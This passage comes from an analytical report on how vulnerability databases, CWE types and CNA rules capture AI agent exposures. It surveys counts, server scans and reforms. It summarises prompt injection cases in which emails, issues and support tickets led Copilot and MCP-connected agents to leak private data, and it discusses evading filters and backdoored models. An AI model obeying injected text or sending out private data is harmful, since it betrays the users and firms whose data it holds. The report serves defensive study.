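| EchoLeak | An email led Copilot to put internal data into an image address | Microsoft; perhaps customers, by excluding external email | CVE-2025-32711 |
| GitHub MCP | A public issue led an agent to publish private data | Users, by limiting access; GitHub, in part, by offering lockdown mode | None, according to Herkos |
| Supabase MCP | A support ticket led an agent to copy private data into a reply | Developers, by changing the database, account or mode; Supabase, in part, through defaults | Neither Willison nor Supabase mentions one |
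| Claude Code | Untrusted text led the agent to send out a file without confirmation | Anthropic, with a new version | CVE-2025-55284 |
| Zed | The agent panel's permission checks were faulty | Zed, with a new version | CVE-2025-55012 |

Cases were more likely to receive identifiers when one supplier could identify a fault in its own product and fix it, although the CVE Program's changing rules for AI systems also played a part. The severity of the possible theft does not explain the difference, because the GitHub and Supabase attacks could also expose highly sensitive data.

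### From a working attack to a success rate

Invariant Labs' one successful test proves that the attack is possible and shows that trusted tools and a capable model were not enough to protect that account. This is strong evidence against the claim that the combination is safe because each part is safe.

A successful demonstration is very weak evidence of how often an attack works. An attack that succeeds only 5% of the time would still work on the first attempt for one researcher in 20, and the others could reword the message until it worked. Neither Invariant Labs nor Ravia reports how many attempts failed. The results also apply to particular models and safeguards from 2025, and the same text might work more or less often on a newer model.

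The demonstrations also do not measure how much of the danger comes from the combination. Supabase's read-only mode and GitHub's lockdown mode each remove one part of Willison's condition, so there is good reason to expect them to stop these attacks. But neither company's announcement compares success rates with the mode on and off. Supabase reports that its warnings worked on less capable models, which it considered easier to fool, but gives no numbers.

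An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the model, the hostile messages and the task the same and changing only which abilities the agent has. Each of Willison's three abilities can be present or absent, which makes eight set-ups. Testing each set-up 100 times would take 800 runs.

In seven of the eight set-ups, at least one necessary ability would be missing, so the theft should never succeed. Any success there would reveal a path that the researchers had overlooked, such as a support ticket that outsiders can read. But a few failures would not rule out such a path. If an attack worked 10% of the time, 30 attempts would still all fail in about 4% of experiments.

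The effect of the number of connected MCP servers would need a separate test. Adding a server might create a new way to steal data, or it might change how the model behaves by giving it more tools. To tell these apart, researchers could start with a set-up that already meets Willison's condition and add servers that provide no new data, untrusted text or ways to send data out. If the attack success rate changed, the number of tools would be affecting the model's behaviour. They could then repeat the test with servers that do provide these.

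Permissions are easier to vary. The Supabase attack could be run first with an account that can read every table, then with one that can read only support tickets. If the model followed the hostile ticket's instructions equally often with both accounts but leaked the tokens only with the first, the narrower permissions would have reduced the harm without making the model more resistant. A test that recorded only whether the model followed the instructions would not show this benefit.

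The number of thefts also depends on how many agents are vulnerable and how many of those attackers target, so even a precise success rate would not be enough to estimate it. Suppose companies run 10,000 agents, 40% of them meet Willison's condition, attackers send hostile text to 5% of those, and one attack in ten succeeds. There would be 20 thefts. If attackers sent hostile text to 50% instead, there would be 200, with no change in the agents or the models. A demonstration shows only that the success rate is above zero and provides no evidence about the other figures.

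Suppliers' reports give partial evidence of whether anyone used these attacks. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call the attack on Copilot the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system, meaning that it worked on a product in actual use, not that criminals used it. CISA's entry in the CVE record, made three days after publication, lists no known exploitation. Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected carries some weight because it ran the service and could examine its own records. Supabase's statement that nobody had reported a leak is weaker evidence, because other people ran its MCP server and a developer whose agent had copied tokens into a support ticket might mistake the leak for an ordinary reply to a customer.

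## 2025 to 2026: what counts of AI-related vulnerability records show

Demonstrations don't show how common dangerous set-ups are. Vulnerability databases seem like a way to find out, because they are public, large and easy to search. Several researchers have counted the AI-related entries in them, but their totals differ widely, mostly because they define "AI-related" differently.

### How many CVE records concern AI

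Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. That is too many to read by hand, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents on an *actor-critic* pattern, in which one agent typically proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system used three categories:

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial AI: attacks on AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
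| AI supply chain: traditional vulnerabilities in the software around AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Non-AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

The system then matched the adversarial records to a NIST list of types of attack on AI. Maugeri found more disclosures of this kind from 2024 onward, but some types were still underrepresented. Maugeri recommends more research on those types, more detailed CVE write-ups, and classifiers that also read full advisories and other sources outside the CVE list.

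The abstract gives no error rate for the classifier, and even a small one would matter with categories this rare. If the classifier had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the non-AI records as adversarial AI, it would have made about 630 mistakes, almost as many as the number of records in the whole category.

TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, from the security company Trend Micro, analysed 330,239 CVE records and found 6,086 from 2018 to 2025 that directly affect AI systems. It counted 2,130 in 2025 alone, more than Maugeri's percentages imply for the whole period from 2021. TrendAI's growth rate implies about 1,580 for 2024, whereas the security company Wallarm reported just over 400 for that year. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* called even Wallarm's total inflated, because it included almost any problem related to an interface between programs, whether or not a model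 was involved.

TrendAI also found that AI-related records grew by 34.6% in 2025, compared with 17.9% for CVE records overall. Some of that growth may come from more searching for flaws. *SoK* (2026), a study of how well language models find software flaws, estimates that the number of CVE records crediting a language model as the finder grew 8.8 times a year between July 2025 and September 2026. Those records also cover non-AI software, but they show how quickly a count can rise without the software becoming more dangerous.

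Counts by product have similar limits. Cynet's *How AI Is Changing CVE Management* attributes more than 1,600 known vulnerabilities to machine learning frameworks such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and MLflow, but gives no source. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* covers more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors and finds evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, or roughly 50. That is useful for deciding which patches to install first, but it doesn't cover attacks like the GitHub leak, which had no CVE.

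### Counting prompt injection

The CWE catalogue has had a type for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since 2024. The page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 CVE records of this type in early December 2026. GCVE's page of the same name listed 19 in mid-October, and vuln.today's listed 17 in November, so the total depends partly on which copy of the data is used.

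Some of these records are probably misclassified. One of the 32 concerns IBM's operating system IBM i, which could load a user's code and run it with administrator privileges. The record contains no reference to a language model. The vuln.today list includes a similar file-loading flaw in a Johnson Controls tool.

Missing records are likely a bigger problem. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. They judged that 260 of the advisories concerned packages built around language models or often used with them. Two researchers read a random sample of 100 and assigned each to one or more of ten risks on a 2025 list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Their agreement was substantial, scoring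 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

They found prompt injection in 18 of the 100 advisories. At the same rate, about 47 of the 260 would involve it, all from one year and one database. That is more than CIRCL's total for the whole CVE list, although some GitHub advisories may not have a CVE identifier. The advisories usually listed other weakness types, most often command injection, in which an attacker slips commands into data a program handles. That label may describe the faulty code correctly but omit that the attack went through the model.

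Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding mistake in AI software. The most common types were old ones, such as code injection and unsafe loading of data. MITRE has a CWE category for such weaknesses, described in *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, but prohibits using it to label vulnerabilities, so nobody can count them by searching for the category's number.

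The researchers learned more about how the parts interacted from the OWASP labels. Supply chain risks appeared in 44 advisories, and *excessive agency* (giving a model too much autonomy or permission) appeared in 20. In seven advisories, an attacker's prompt influenced the model's output, the software failed to check that output, and the output reached something that could act. The advisory format has no field for any of this, so the researchers had to work it out from the text.

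A recent CVE record for Amazon's Kiro Web, a hosted tool for programmers, has the same limitation. An attacker could run commands in a customer's environment if an agent repeated malicious content, but only with certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next. The models appear only in the record's description. The field for affected versions contains a range of dates because customers do not install Kiro Web themselves.

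A large number of records can therefore still cover exposures poorly. A popular library with 50 repaired bugs may add 50 records to the CVE list, while 50 firms that each build the leaky office assistant may add none. The finding that AI software has mostly familiar weaknesses is also less surprising because GitHub's advisories describe faults in packages and would not normally include a firm's own combination of tools.

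### Scanning for open servers

Researchers can avoid the databases' rules by testing systems directly. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet. They found 28,715 candidates with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and sent each the opening message of an MCP session. They received 7,973 valid replies.

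Of those servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 29% required a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program access to an account without sharing their password.

The researchers checked 100 servers at random, and all but one were real MCP servers. Duplicates may be a larger source of error. When the team selected 1,118 of the OAuth servers for closer testing, it removed 387 as redundant and found 32 that required no authentication after all. The full set of 7,973 probably contains duplicates too, which would distort the percentages if some kinds of server were duplicated more than others.

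Open servers are not always dangerous, and most of those the team examined were tests or demonstrations. But one let anyone search more than 5,000 customer records, although its owner had meant it for internal use. The researchers obtained a CVE identifier for this case, so the CVE list does sometimes include an organisation's failure to protect its own service.

The team tested 119 servers more closely and found 325 flaws in how they used OAuth, with at least one on every server. It had excluded 316 servers because strict company controls blocked the tests, so the rest may have been less well protected than average. The whole project produced nine CVE identifiers. One identifier can cover several flaws, and some reports may still have been pending, but anyone relying on the CVE list would have seen far fewer problems than the researchers found.

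*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) used 11 sources to find MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and tested the behaviour of 414. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, though some of these may have authenticated with keys. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. Neither set of servers was a random sample, and Padilla cites a separate search that had found more than 21,000 public servers by May.

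Padilla's closest measure of excessive permission is a count of 687 tools that could run operating system commands without access controls. One server can offer many such tools, so the count does not show how many servers were affected. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla sees this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, but short experiments and temporary outages would produce the same result. Whatever the cause, a public record of each server would quickly go out of date.

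Similar problems affect software that runs the models themselves. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports tests of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. In a sample of 384, about 75% of requests for a list of the installed models succeeded without a login. If the sample was random, the margin of error is a little over four percentage points.

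None of these scans would find the office assistant, which has no public address. They would also miss MCP servers that run on an employee's own computer, where outsiders cannot reach them but they have that employee's access to files. Even for a public server, a scan can list the tools but cannot show which agents use them, what other data those agents can read, or whether a person approves their actions. Scans are good evidence that public servers often lack authentication, but they reveal little about effective authority.

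### NIST stops adding details to every record

Counting vulnerabilities by weakness or product became harder on 15 April 2026, when NIST stopped trying to add these details to every CVE record in the NVD. It had added them to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear its backlog. CVE submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025.

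NIST now prioritizes flaws under attack, software that the federal government uses, and critical software. The Hacker News' *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14028, a US order on cybersecurity, defines "critical". NIST still lists other records but labels them "Lowest Priority". It moved backlogged records from before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to request details on a particular record, and NIST will add them as resources allow.

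The notice does not mention AI, and major AI products may well qualify. But a new open-source agent framework could meet none of the three criteria if the government does not use it and nobody has noticed an attack. Its record would then contain only what the CNA or CISA had supplied. Yang and colleagues add that established databases often lack the signatures needed to recognise AI software, and that some projects use version labels such as "b7824", which scanners designed for ordinary version numbers can misread. A company could therefore run a vulnerable component that has a CVE record and still receive no warning.

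If the number of NVD records labeled with a certain weakness type falls after April 2026, the reason may be that NIST is adding fewer labels.

### OWASP compares votes with incidents

OWASP used to rank the risks of language models by practitioners' judgement. For *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to the security company ReversingLabs, 6,639 of them had enough detail for classifiers to sort. Votes made up three-quarters of the final ranking and incidents one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

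Prompt injection came first in the vote and in the final list, but based on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to prevent these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases.

That may be true, but the incident data cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if attacks were rare, if people filed them under other weaknesses, or if databases had no place for them. Some evidence supports the last two explanations. Shifat and colleagues found prompt injection in advisories labelled as command injection, and the GitHub leak apparently never received a CVE. OWASP's incidents also include both possible attacks and alleged harms.

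Excessive agency, which is closer to the problem of unsafe authority, rose from sixth place to third. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that both the votes and the incidents supported this rise. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone, though practitioners may have based their votes partly on the same public cases.

### How to estimate what the databases exclude

Cases that a database's rules exclude never become entries, so they cannot be counted from its records, even with a better classifier. Other cases go unreported, so no one applies the rules to them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

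CNAs and companies that accept vulnerability reports could publish how many they reject and why. This would take fairly little effort and would show how often people try to report an exposure and fail. These figures would not include exposures that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting.

To include those, researchers would have to inspect a random sample of agents inside companies, including their tools, credentials and controls. Suppose they inspected 400 agents and found that 120 could leak private data to a stranger, and that a CVE record described a cause in six of those cases. They could estimate that 30% of agents were exposed, give or take about 4.5 percentage points, and that the CVE list covered about 5% of the exposures. The main difficulty would be getting access. Companies that agreed to take part might be more careful than the rest, and some would not have a complete list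 of their agents to sample from.

Inspectors would also miss some exposures. Researchers could estimate how many with *capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count wild animals. Two teams would examine the same agents separately. Suppose one team found 60 exposures, the other found 50, and 30 were on both lists. The second team would have found half of the first team's exposures, so its 50 would probably be about half of all exposures, and the total would be around 100. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same difficult cases. The CVE list could not replace one of the teams, because its rules exclude some exposures.

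These designs would measure how common exposures are, but not how much harm they cause. To measure harm, researchers could randomly sample cases from insurers or from firms that investigate break-ins, and record whether each attack depended on a defect, an exposure or both, and whether a CVE record existed beforehand. The sample would still miss undetected thefts.

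## 2024 to 2026: how the CVE Program drew its boundary for AI systems

A condition enters the CVE list only if a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) decides that it is a vulnerability. More than 530 organisations can make that decision, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and they all follow the same rulebook. The CVE Board approved version 4.0 in May 2024, version 4.1 in May 2025 and version 4.2.0 in August 2026.

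Version 4.0 of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* already prohibited CNAs from basing a decision only on the type of technology, and gave AI and machine learning as examples, though no version of the rules has a chapter on AI. A CNA therefore cannot reject a report just because it concerns a language model, but it can still reject one for other reasons, such as the lack of a product to name.

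All three versions also define a vulnerability in the same way. Part of the definition covers a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, and another part covers "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The second part seems broad enough to include the office assistant that leaks salaries, because the firm surely has at least an implicit policy against sending its salary file to strangers. The more specific rules, rather than this definition, exclude most exposures.

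In the table, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice.

| Rule in version 4.2.0 | What it means for a CNA |
|---|---|
| 4.1.3 | Should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not a well-documented or commonly understood change that an authorised user made |
| 4.1.9 | Should consider whether a supplier could fix two problems independently when deciding whether they are separate vulnerabilities |
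| 4.1.10 | Should treat conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination as one vulnerability |
| 4.2.3 | Must not decide on the type of technology alone |
| 4.2.14 | If products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, must give each its own identifier if a secure way to use that product exists, and must use a single identifier if none exists |
| 4.4.3 | Should assign an identifier if an honest effort does not produce a clear decision |

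### What makes a default insecure

Version 4.0 of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* stated the rule on settings in two sentences. Version 4.1 left both unchanged, and neither version explained what "insecure" meant.

The CVE Board's public records contain little of the debate. The January 2025 minutes list a proposed vote "to allow CNAs to assign for insecure default configurations" for a future meeting. This is odd, because a rule in force since August 2024 already recommended that CNAs do so. The minutes record no arguments, so it is hard to know whether members disagreed with the rule or just found it unclear.

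Version 4.2.0 added criteria for deciding whether a default counts as a vulnerability. A CNA must make a reasonable effort to understand the default, and should consider the documentation, what people generally know about the product, and how they commonly use it. It should count a default that produces surprising or poorly documented behaviour, or that enables direct exploitation. It may decline to count a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. The CVE Program acknowledges that these decisions may lead to more disputes than others.

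CVE-2026-49257 is an easy case to classify. It covers mcp-pinot, a program that lets AI systems query the Apache Pinot database. By default, versions up to 3.0.1 accepted requests without a login from anyone who could reach the program over the network, and passed them to the database using the program's credentials. A stranger could therefore use the program as a confused deputy.

Deciding whether to assign an identifier is harder when a dangerous default comes with a clear warning. If mcp-pinot's installation page had told every user to put the program behind a firewall, one criterion would still have supported assigning an identifier, but another would have let the CNA refuse. Version 4.2.0 does not specify which criterion takes priority.

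Either answer is defensible. Many customers never change a default, so one correction by the supplier can protect far more people than a warning can. But almost any useful network service is risky in the wrong place. If every such default counted, the list might fill up with ordinary features, a risk it also faced when "exposure" had its broader 1999 meaning.

Under another new rule, when a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree that the vulnerability existed. This makes it harder for them to dismiss a real problem, but a supplier can avoid the rule by describing the change as something other than a vulnerability fix. CSO Online's *Why some security fixes never reach your vulnerability dashboard* (2026) describes suppliers that close a researcher's report and later ship the fix as a "hardening improvement", without requesting an identifier.

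### The office assistant in three variants

Suppose a supplier sells the office assistant as a finished product that, by default, can read mail, open files and send web requests to any address without approval. One email from a stranger is enough to exploit this, so a CNA should probably treat the default as a vulnerability. The record would name the assistant and its affected versions, and the supplier could fix the vulnerability by requiring approval for web requests. The 2025 Claude Code record is a precedent, since it gives an overly broad default list of permitted commands as the cause.

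The supplier might reply that the risk of prompt injection is documented and widely known. That is true of nearly every agent, so if CNAs accepted this argument, the rule on defaults would have little effect on agents. The supplier may also be the CNA with the first right to decide. If the problem is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier.

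Suppose the supplier ships the assistant with web requests switched off, and an administrator at the firm switches them on after reading a page that explains the danger. The same email would leak the same salaries, but a CNA should not count this as a vulnerability, because the rules are based on who is responsible for the choice rather than how dangerous the result is. If the supplier had labelled the switch "richer answers" and not mentioned the danger, the firm's change would not be well documented, and the case for an identifier would be stronger.

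Suppose one supplier sells an assistant that can read mail and files but cannot send anything out. Another sells a tool that sends web requests, and a firm connects the two through MCP. Data can leak only when the two are combined, so under the rule on combined conditions the leak would count as at most one vulnerability. The rulebook's example is two coding errors, one of which can occur only when the other does, and the same supplier would normally fix both. Here, either supplier could stop the leak, one by restricting what the assistant passes to tools and the other by restricting where the tool sends requests.

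The rule on using another product's functionality helps decide between them. A product can use a web tool securely by limiting which addresses the tool can reach or by requiring approval, so the identifier belongs to whichever product uses the tool insecurely. That would be the assistant if its supplier had built the tool in, but the firm made this connection, so the insecure product is the firm's own system. CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, so the list leaves the firm's system out.

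If, as someone might object, there is no secure way to let a model read strangers' text while it can act on private data, the rule would require a single identifier for the shared problem. That identifier would apply to a very large number of agents, and a firm that found it on a scanner's report would still not know whether its own agent could leak anything.

CNAs are advised to assign when in doubt, so that people can at least name and discuss a "vulnerability-like" issue. This advice does not cover the third variant, because it applies only when a CNA cannot decide, and here another rule points clearly to refusal. A CNA must also stay within its scope, which for a supplier is often its own products and not a customer's combination of them.

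A flaw that arises from a combination of products can get a CVE identifier when one supplier accepts responsibility for it. The flaw in Amazon's Kiro Web appeared only with certain models from other companies. But the record that CIRCL republishes attributes it to Kiro Web's failure to sanitize content that its agent repeated, so Amazon could treat it as a fault in its own product and fix the service for all users.

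### Filters that attackers can evade

Many suppliers respond to prompt injection by adding a filter that looks for hostile instructions. Versions 4.0 and 4.1 of the CNA rules recommended against counting an attack that evades detection as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. Under version 4.2.0, which covers any "inherently imperfect" detection or protection, a CNA should count a bypass only in cases such as a fundamentally ineffective technique or a specific vulnerability in the supplier's implementation.

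EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved both kinds of failure. Under the current rule, bypassing the prompt injection filter would probably not count as a vulnerability by itself, because no such filter catches everything. The gap in Copilot's link filter looks more like a specific fault.

This distinction is sensible because attackers can reword a message endlessly, and the list cannot hold a record for each version. But it also means a firm that relies on such a filter may never get an alert when attackers learn to evade it.

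The boundary can change, because the program must consider updating its rules if people come to agree about a "vulnerability-like" issue. CNAs may also recognise new vulnerabilities when attitudes change, as happened with protocols that send data unencrypted. If suppliers and customers one day regard an agent with unrestricted access to mail, files and the web as plainly unacceptable, a CNA could treat a product that ships this way as vulnerable, even if its code had not changed. New rules would not apply to identifiers that CNAs had already assigned.

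### Whether a model can have a CVE

The rule on technology leaves open where the fault lies when an attacker misuses a model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it almost always lies in the surrounding software. A model is a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. According to NVIDIA, most proposed CVEs for models really concern a flaw in that software, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical behaviour that models have in common.

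Before assigning an identifier to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Its answer to both is no for most known attacks. If someone copies a model by sending it millions of queries, for example, the model has answered each one as intended, and the fault is in the service for not limiting access. If a model file runs an attacker's code when someone opens it, the fault is in the file format or the program that opened it.

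NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker repeatedly queries a database through a badly written web application and works out the database's contents from the responses. The database operates as designed, so the CVE is assigned to the web application.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. An application cannot reliably separate the two for a language model, but it can limit what the model can cause, so there is still good reason to hold the application's supplier responsible. Kiro Web supports NVIDIA's position too, because the danger varied between models and the fix was in the application.

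Exposures are difficult to handle because the customer may have assembled the "application". NVIDIA's approach correctly focuses on the office assistant's permissions and connections, but the CVE list has no place for that application.

NVIDIA makes one possible exception for models with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. An attacker can create one by planting malicious examples in the training data. The resulting model is a specific, identifiable file, which may justify a CVE.

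Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) mainly uses cases like this to argue for wider coverage. The security company says that CVE focuses on vulnerabilities and leaves out malicious components, such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It wants standards for AI vulnerabilities added to established systems like CVE, because organisations already use these systems and it expects them to adopt additions faster than a separate scheme. It also supports a US government proposal for a centre that would share information about threats to AI.

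The two companies' positions are closer than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both accept that somebody should track backdoored models, though NVIDIA thinks that checking where a model came from will often work better than a CVE. The rules already allow some of what Palo Alto Networks wants, because a CNA *may* treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious. A public model that an attacker had altered would seem to qualify, but a dataset that was malicious from the start would be harder to include.

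Each company also has a commercial interest. NVIDIA releases models and might have to answer for CVEs assigned to them, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products. Neither proposal would cover the office assistant, because nobody tampered with its model and its danger comes from permissions the firm granted.

### The working group's playbook

The CVE AI Working Group took a position similar to NVIDIA's. In January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI problems should receive identifiers, and the Board agreed to explain the group's findings in a blog post. The program published a post on the subject in February.

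By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI features. It covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. According to CVE Board minutes, the group thought most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members wanted the playbook to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits, and supported adding case studies of real assignments to the CVE website.

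It is unclear whether the group ever published the playbook. In October 2025 the Board was still discussing whether to make it a white paper or a blog post. A CWE page on AI weaknesses from April 2026 cites the February 2025 blog post but no playbook, and the August 2026 rules do not list one among other useful documents. CNAs that handle AI products may therefore still rely mainly on the general rules.

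### Choosing a weakness type

Once a CNA accepts a vulnerability, it has to describe the type or cause, preferably with an entry from CWE. The obvious entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's instructions.

However, according to the entry's guidance, another type might fit better if the product used a third-party source that it should not have trusted, as can happen in *indirect* prompt injection. The stranger's email to the office assistant is an example. Analysts who follow the guidance might therefore exclude many attacks that depend on how an agent is connected from CWE-1427. This is another reason not to measure prompt injection by the number of CWE-1427 records.

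CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly check what a generative model produces. It would apply to an assistant whose software sends any web request the model writes, even when the URL contains salary figures.

CWE also has an entry for confused deputies, CWE-441. But CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of 17 weaknesses published in April 2026, leaves it out. The selection does include server-side request forgery, the kind of confused deputy that AWS suspected in the Capital One breach.

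In September 2025, CWE added CWE-1434, which applies when the settings that control how a model generates answers cause too many errors or unexpected results (CWE, 2025). It would not cover a setting that lets an agent send web requests without approval. CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, is closer to the problem of authority, and CWE now lists "excessive agency" as another name for it. It fits an assistant that can open the salary file without needing to. A payroll assistant does need that access, which is dangerous only when combined with strangers' mail and open web access.

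CWE can describe combinations of weaknesses as chains or composites. A *chain* is a set of weaknesses that an attacker must reach one after another, and a *composite* is a set that must all be present at once. The office assistant's combination of mail, file and web access is not a composite, because each member of a composite has to be a weakness and reading mail is a useful function. It resembles one in that removing any of the three would stop this leak.

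CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, changed the structure of the catalogue more than its coverage of agents. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) describes several additions:

- *Dimensions* state which aspects of a weakness an entry is about, such as a behaviour or a type of resource.
- An *overlaps* relationship connects entries whose subjects partly coincide, and notes can explain any relationship.
- Entries can refer to stages specific to AI development when they explain how people introduce, detect or reduce a weakness.

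The release also added 16 weaknesses, for a total of 956, and renamed "categories" to "groupings". Tools that read the old format can use a parallel release, CWE 4.21.

These changes could make classification more consistent. An analyst might be able to see how prompt injection overlaps with command injection instead of guessing which label others used. But CWE's relationships connect types of weakness, so they cannot record that a particular firm's mail, file and web tools share an agent.

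### A CVE for a malicious release

CVE already covers more than mistakes in a supplier's code. On 22 April 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Bitwarden password manager's command-line tool on npm, a public site for sharing JavaScript packages. They had reached Bitwarden's publishing process through a compromised automation tool. For about 90 minutes, developers who installed version 2026.4.0 also installed a program that stole their login tokens for cloud services, GitHub and npm.

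Bitwarden issued CVE-2026-42994 about nine days later. Bitwarden's programmers had no faulty code of their own to correct, and the malicious version was no longer being distributed. As CSO Online points out, the record was mainly useful for warning anyone who had installed that version to treat their credentials as stolen. Updating to a newer version would not have made those credentials safe again.

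The rules leave such cases to a CNA's discretion, and the results are uneven. The Bitwarden release was part of the Shai-Hulud campaign, whose earlier waves had infected more than 700 packages. Most of those packages never got a CVE identifier. CSO Online suggests that Bitwarden's did because it involved one identifiable package and one bad version.

This suggests that a condition without a coding error can be added to the CVE list more easily than one without a product and version. The malicious release fits the usual format well because a scanner can search a developer's machine for version 2026.4.0, whereas the office assistant's combination of permissions has no version number.

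CSO Online also describes cases between these two, including a campaign of 30 *skills* (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent). The skills performed useful tasks, but they also registered the user's agent with an outside server, created a cryptocurrency wallet and checked for new tasks every four hours. Each skill was an identifiable public product, but no attacker had altered a legitimate version, and the code did what its author intended. A CNA would struggle to decide whether this was a vulnerability, malicious software or an unwelcome feature.

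### Reforms for volume and for exposures

Most recent proposals for CVE respond to the number of reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), an industry body forecast about 50,000 new records for 2026, and the analyst Jerry Gamblin expected 70,135. By mid-November the actual number had far exceeded both forecasts.

The CVE Program held an online forum on AI-assisted discovery that July, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In its summary, the CVE Program (2026) reports that some participants had received at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before, including many duplicates and false findings. They asked for better evidence in reports, more automation and more help for volunteers who maintain open-source software. Gamblin argued against panic, saying that CVE is a naming system and that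 a longer list does not necessarily mean greater danger.

Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys, one of the panellists, raised a problem much closer to exposures. Abbasi said that individual vulnerabilities may not be enough to understand a real attack path, and that CVE information should better represent how they connect. Ray Carney of Tenable, another security company, added that an organisation cannot use a CVE record to decide what to fix first without information such as whether attackers can reach the flaw in its systems. The forum reached no clear consensus on broader changes, and its list of follow-up actions does not mention chains of vulnerabilities.

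The program is also testing a new role for leading AI companies, whose models can find flaws faster than existing processes can handle. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* initially lasts six months. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate it. They cannot assign identifiers for a product whose supplier is already a CNA. For other suppliers' products, they may assign identifiers after 72 hours if no other CNA has. In August 2026 the CVE Board confirmed that the pilot operates within the existing rules and scopes, and asked for a review of concerns about duplicates, scope and credit.

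The pilot is mainly meant to manage volume, but some of its advice would help with exposures. It recommends recording the configurations, login requirements and other conditions that an attack depends on. It also suggests asking a model whether the real problem is that a feature "should not have been exposed in the default configuration". A researcher who followed this advice might describe a dangerous set-up that an ordinary record would leave out.

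But participants in the pilot are also told not to assign an identifier if the set-up that exposes a flaw to untrusted input is unsupported or has little real-world importance. This should reduce far-fetched reports. It could also exclude risky combinations that are common, because companies often connect agents to tools in ways that no supplier has tested or agreed to support.

| Reform | Main purpose | Effect on exposures |
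|---|---|---|
| Criteria for defaults in version 4.2.0 | Clearer decisions about settings | Helps with risky defaults, but not with customers' own choices |
| Abbasi's proposal on chains | Showing how vulnerabilities connect | Would help when the links in an attack path have CVEs |
| Pilot for AI companies | Managing a large number of new findings | Some help, if participants record the conditions for an attack |
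| CISA's proposed quality framework | More accurate records | Little, because it concerns vulnerabilities already on the list |
| NIST's limits on adding details in the NVD | Concentrating on the most important records | None, and it may leave some AI products with sparser records |
| CWE 5.0 | More precise weakness types | Slight, because it does not describe particular systems |

Of these, the proposal on chains comes closest to the way attack graphs represent danger. It might have allowed two linked records for EchoLeak, one for the gap in the link filter and one for the Teams service that relayed the data. But a link between CVE records needs a record at each end. In the office assistant's attack path, the mail, file and web tools all work correctly, so there may be no records to link. To cover that path, the program would have to let a chain include ordinary functions and permissions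 as well as vulnerabilities, and the forum's summary includes no such proposal.

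## 2025 to 2026: scoring the severity of agent exposures

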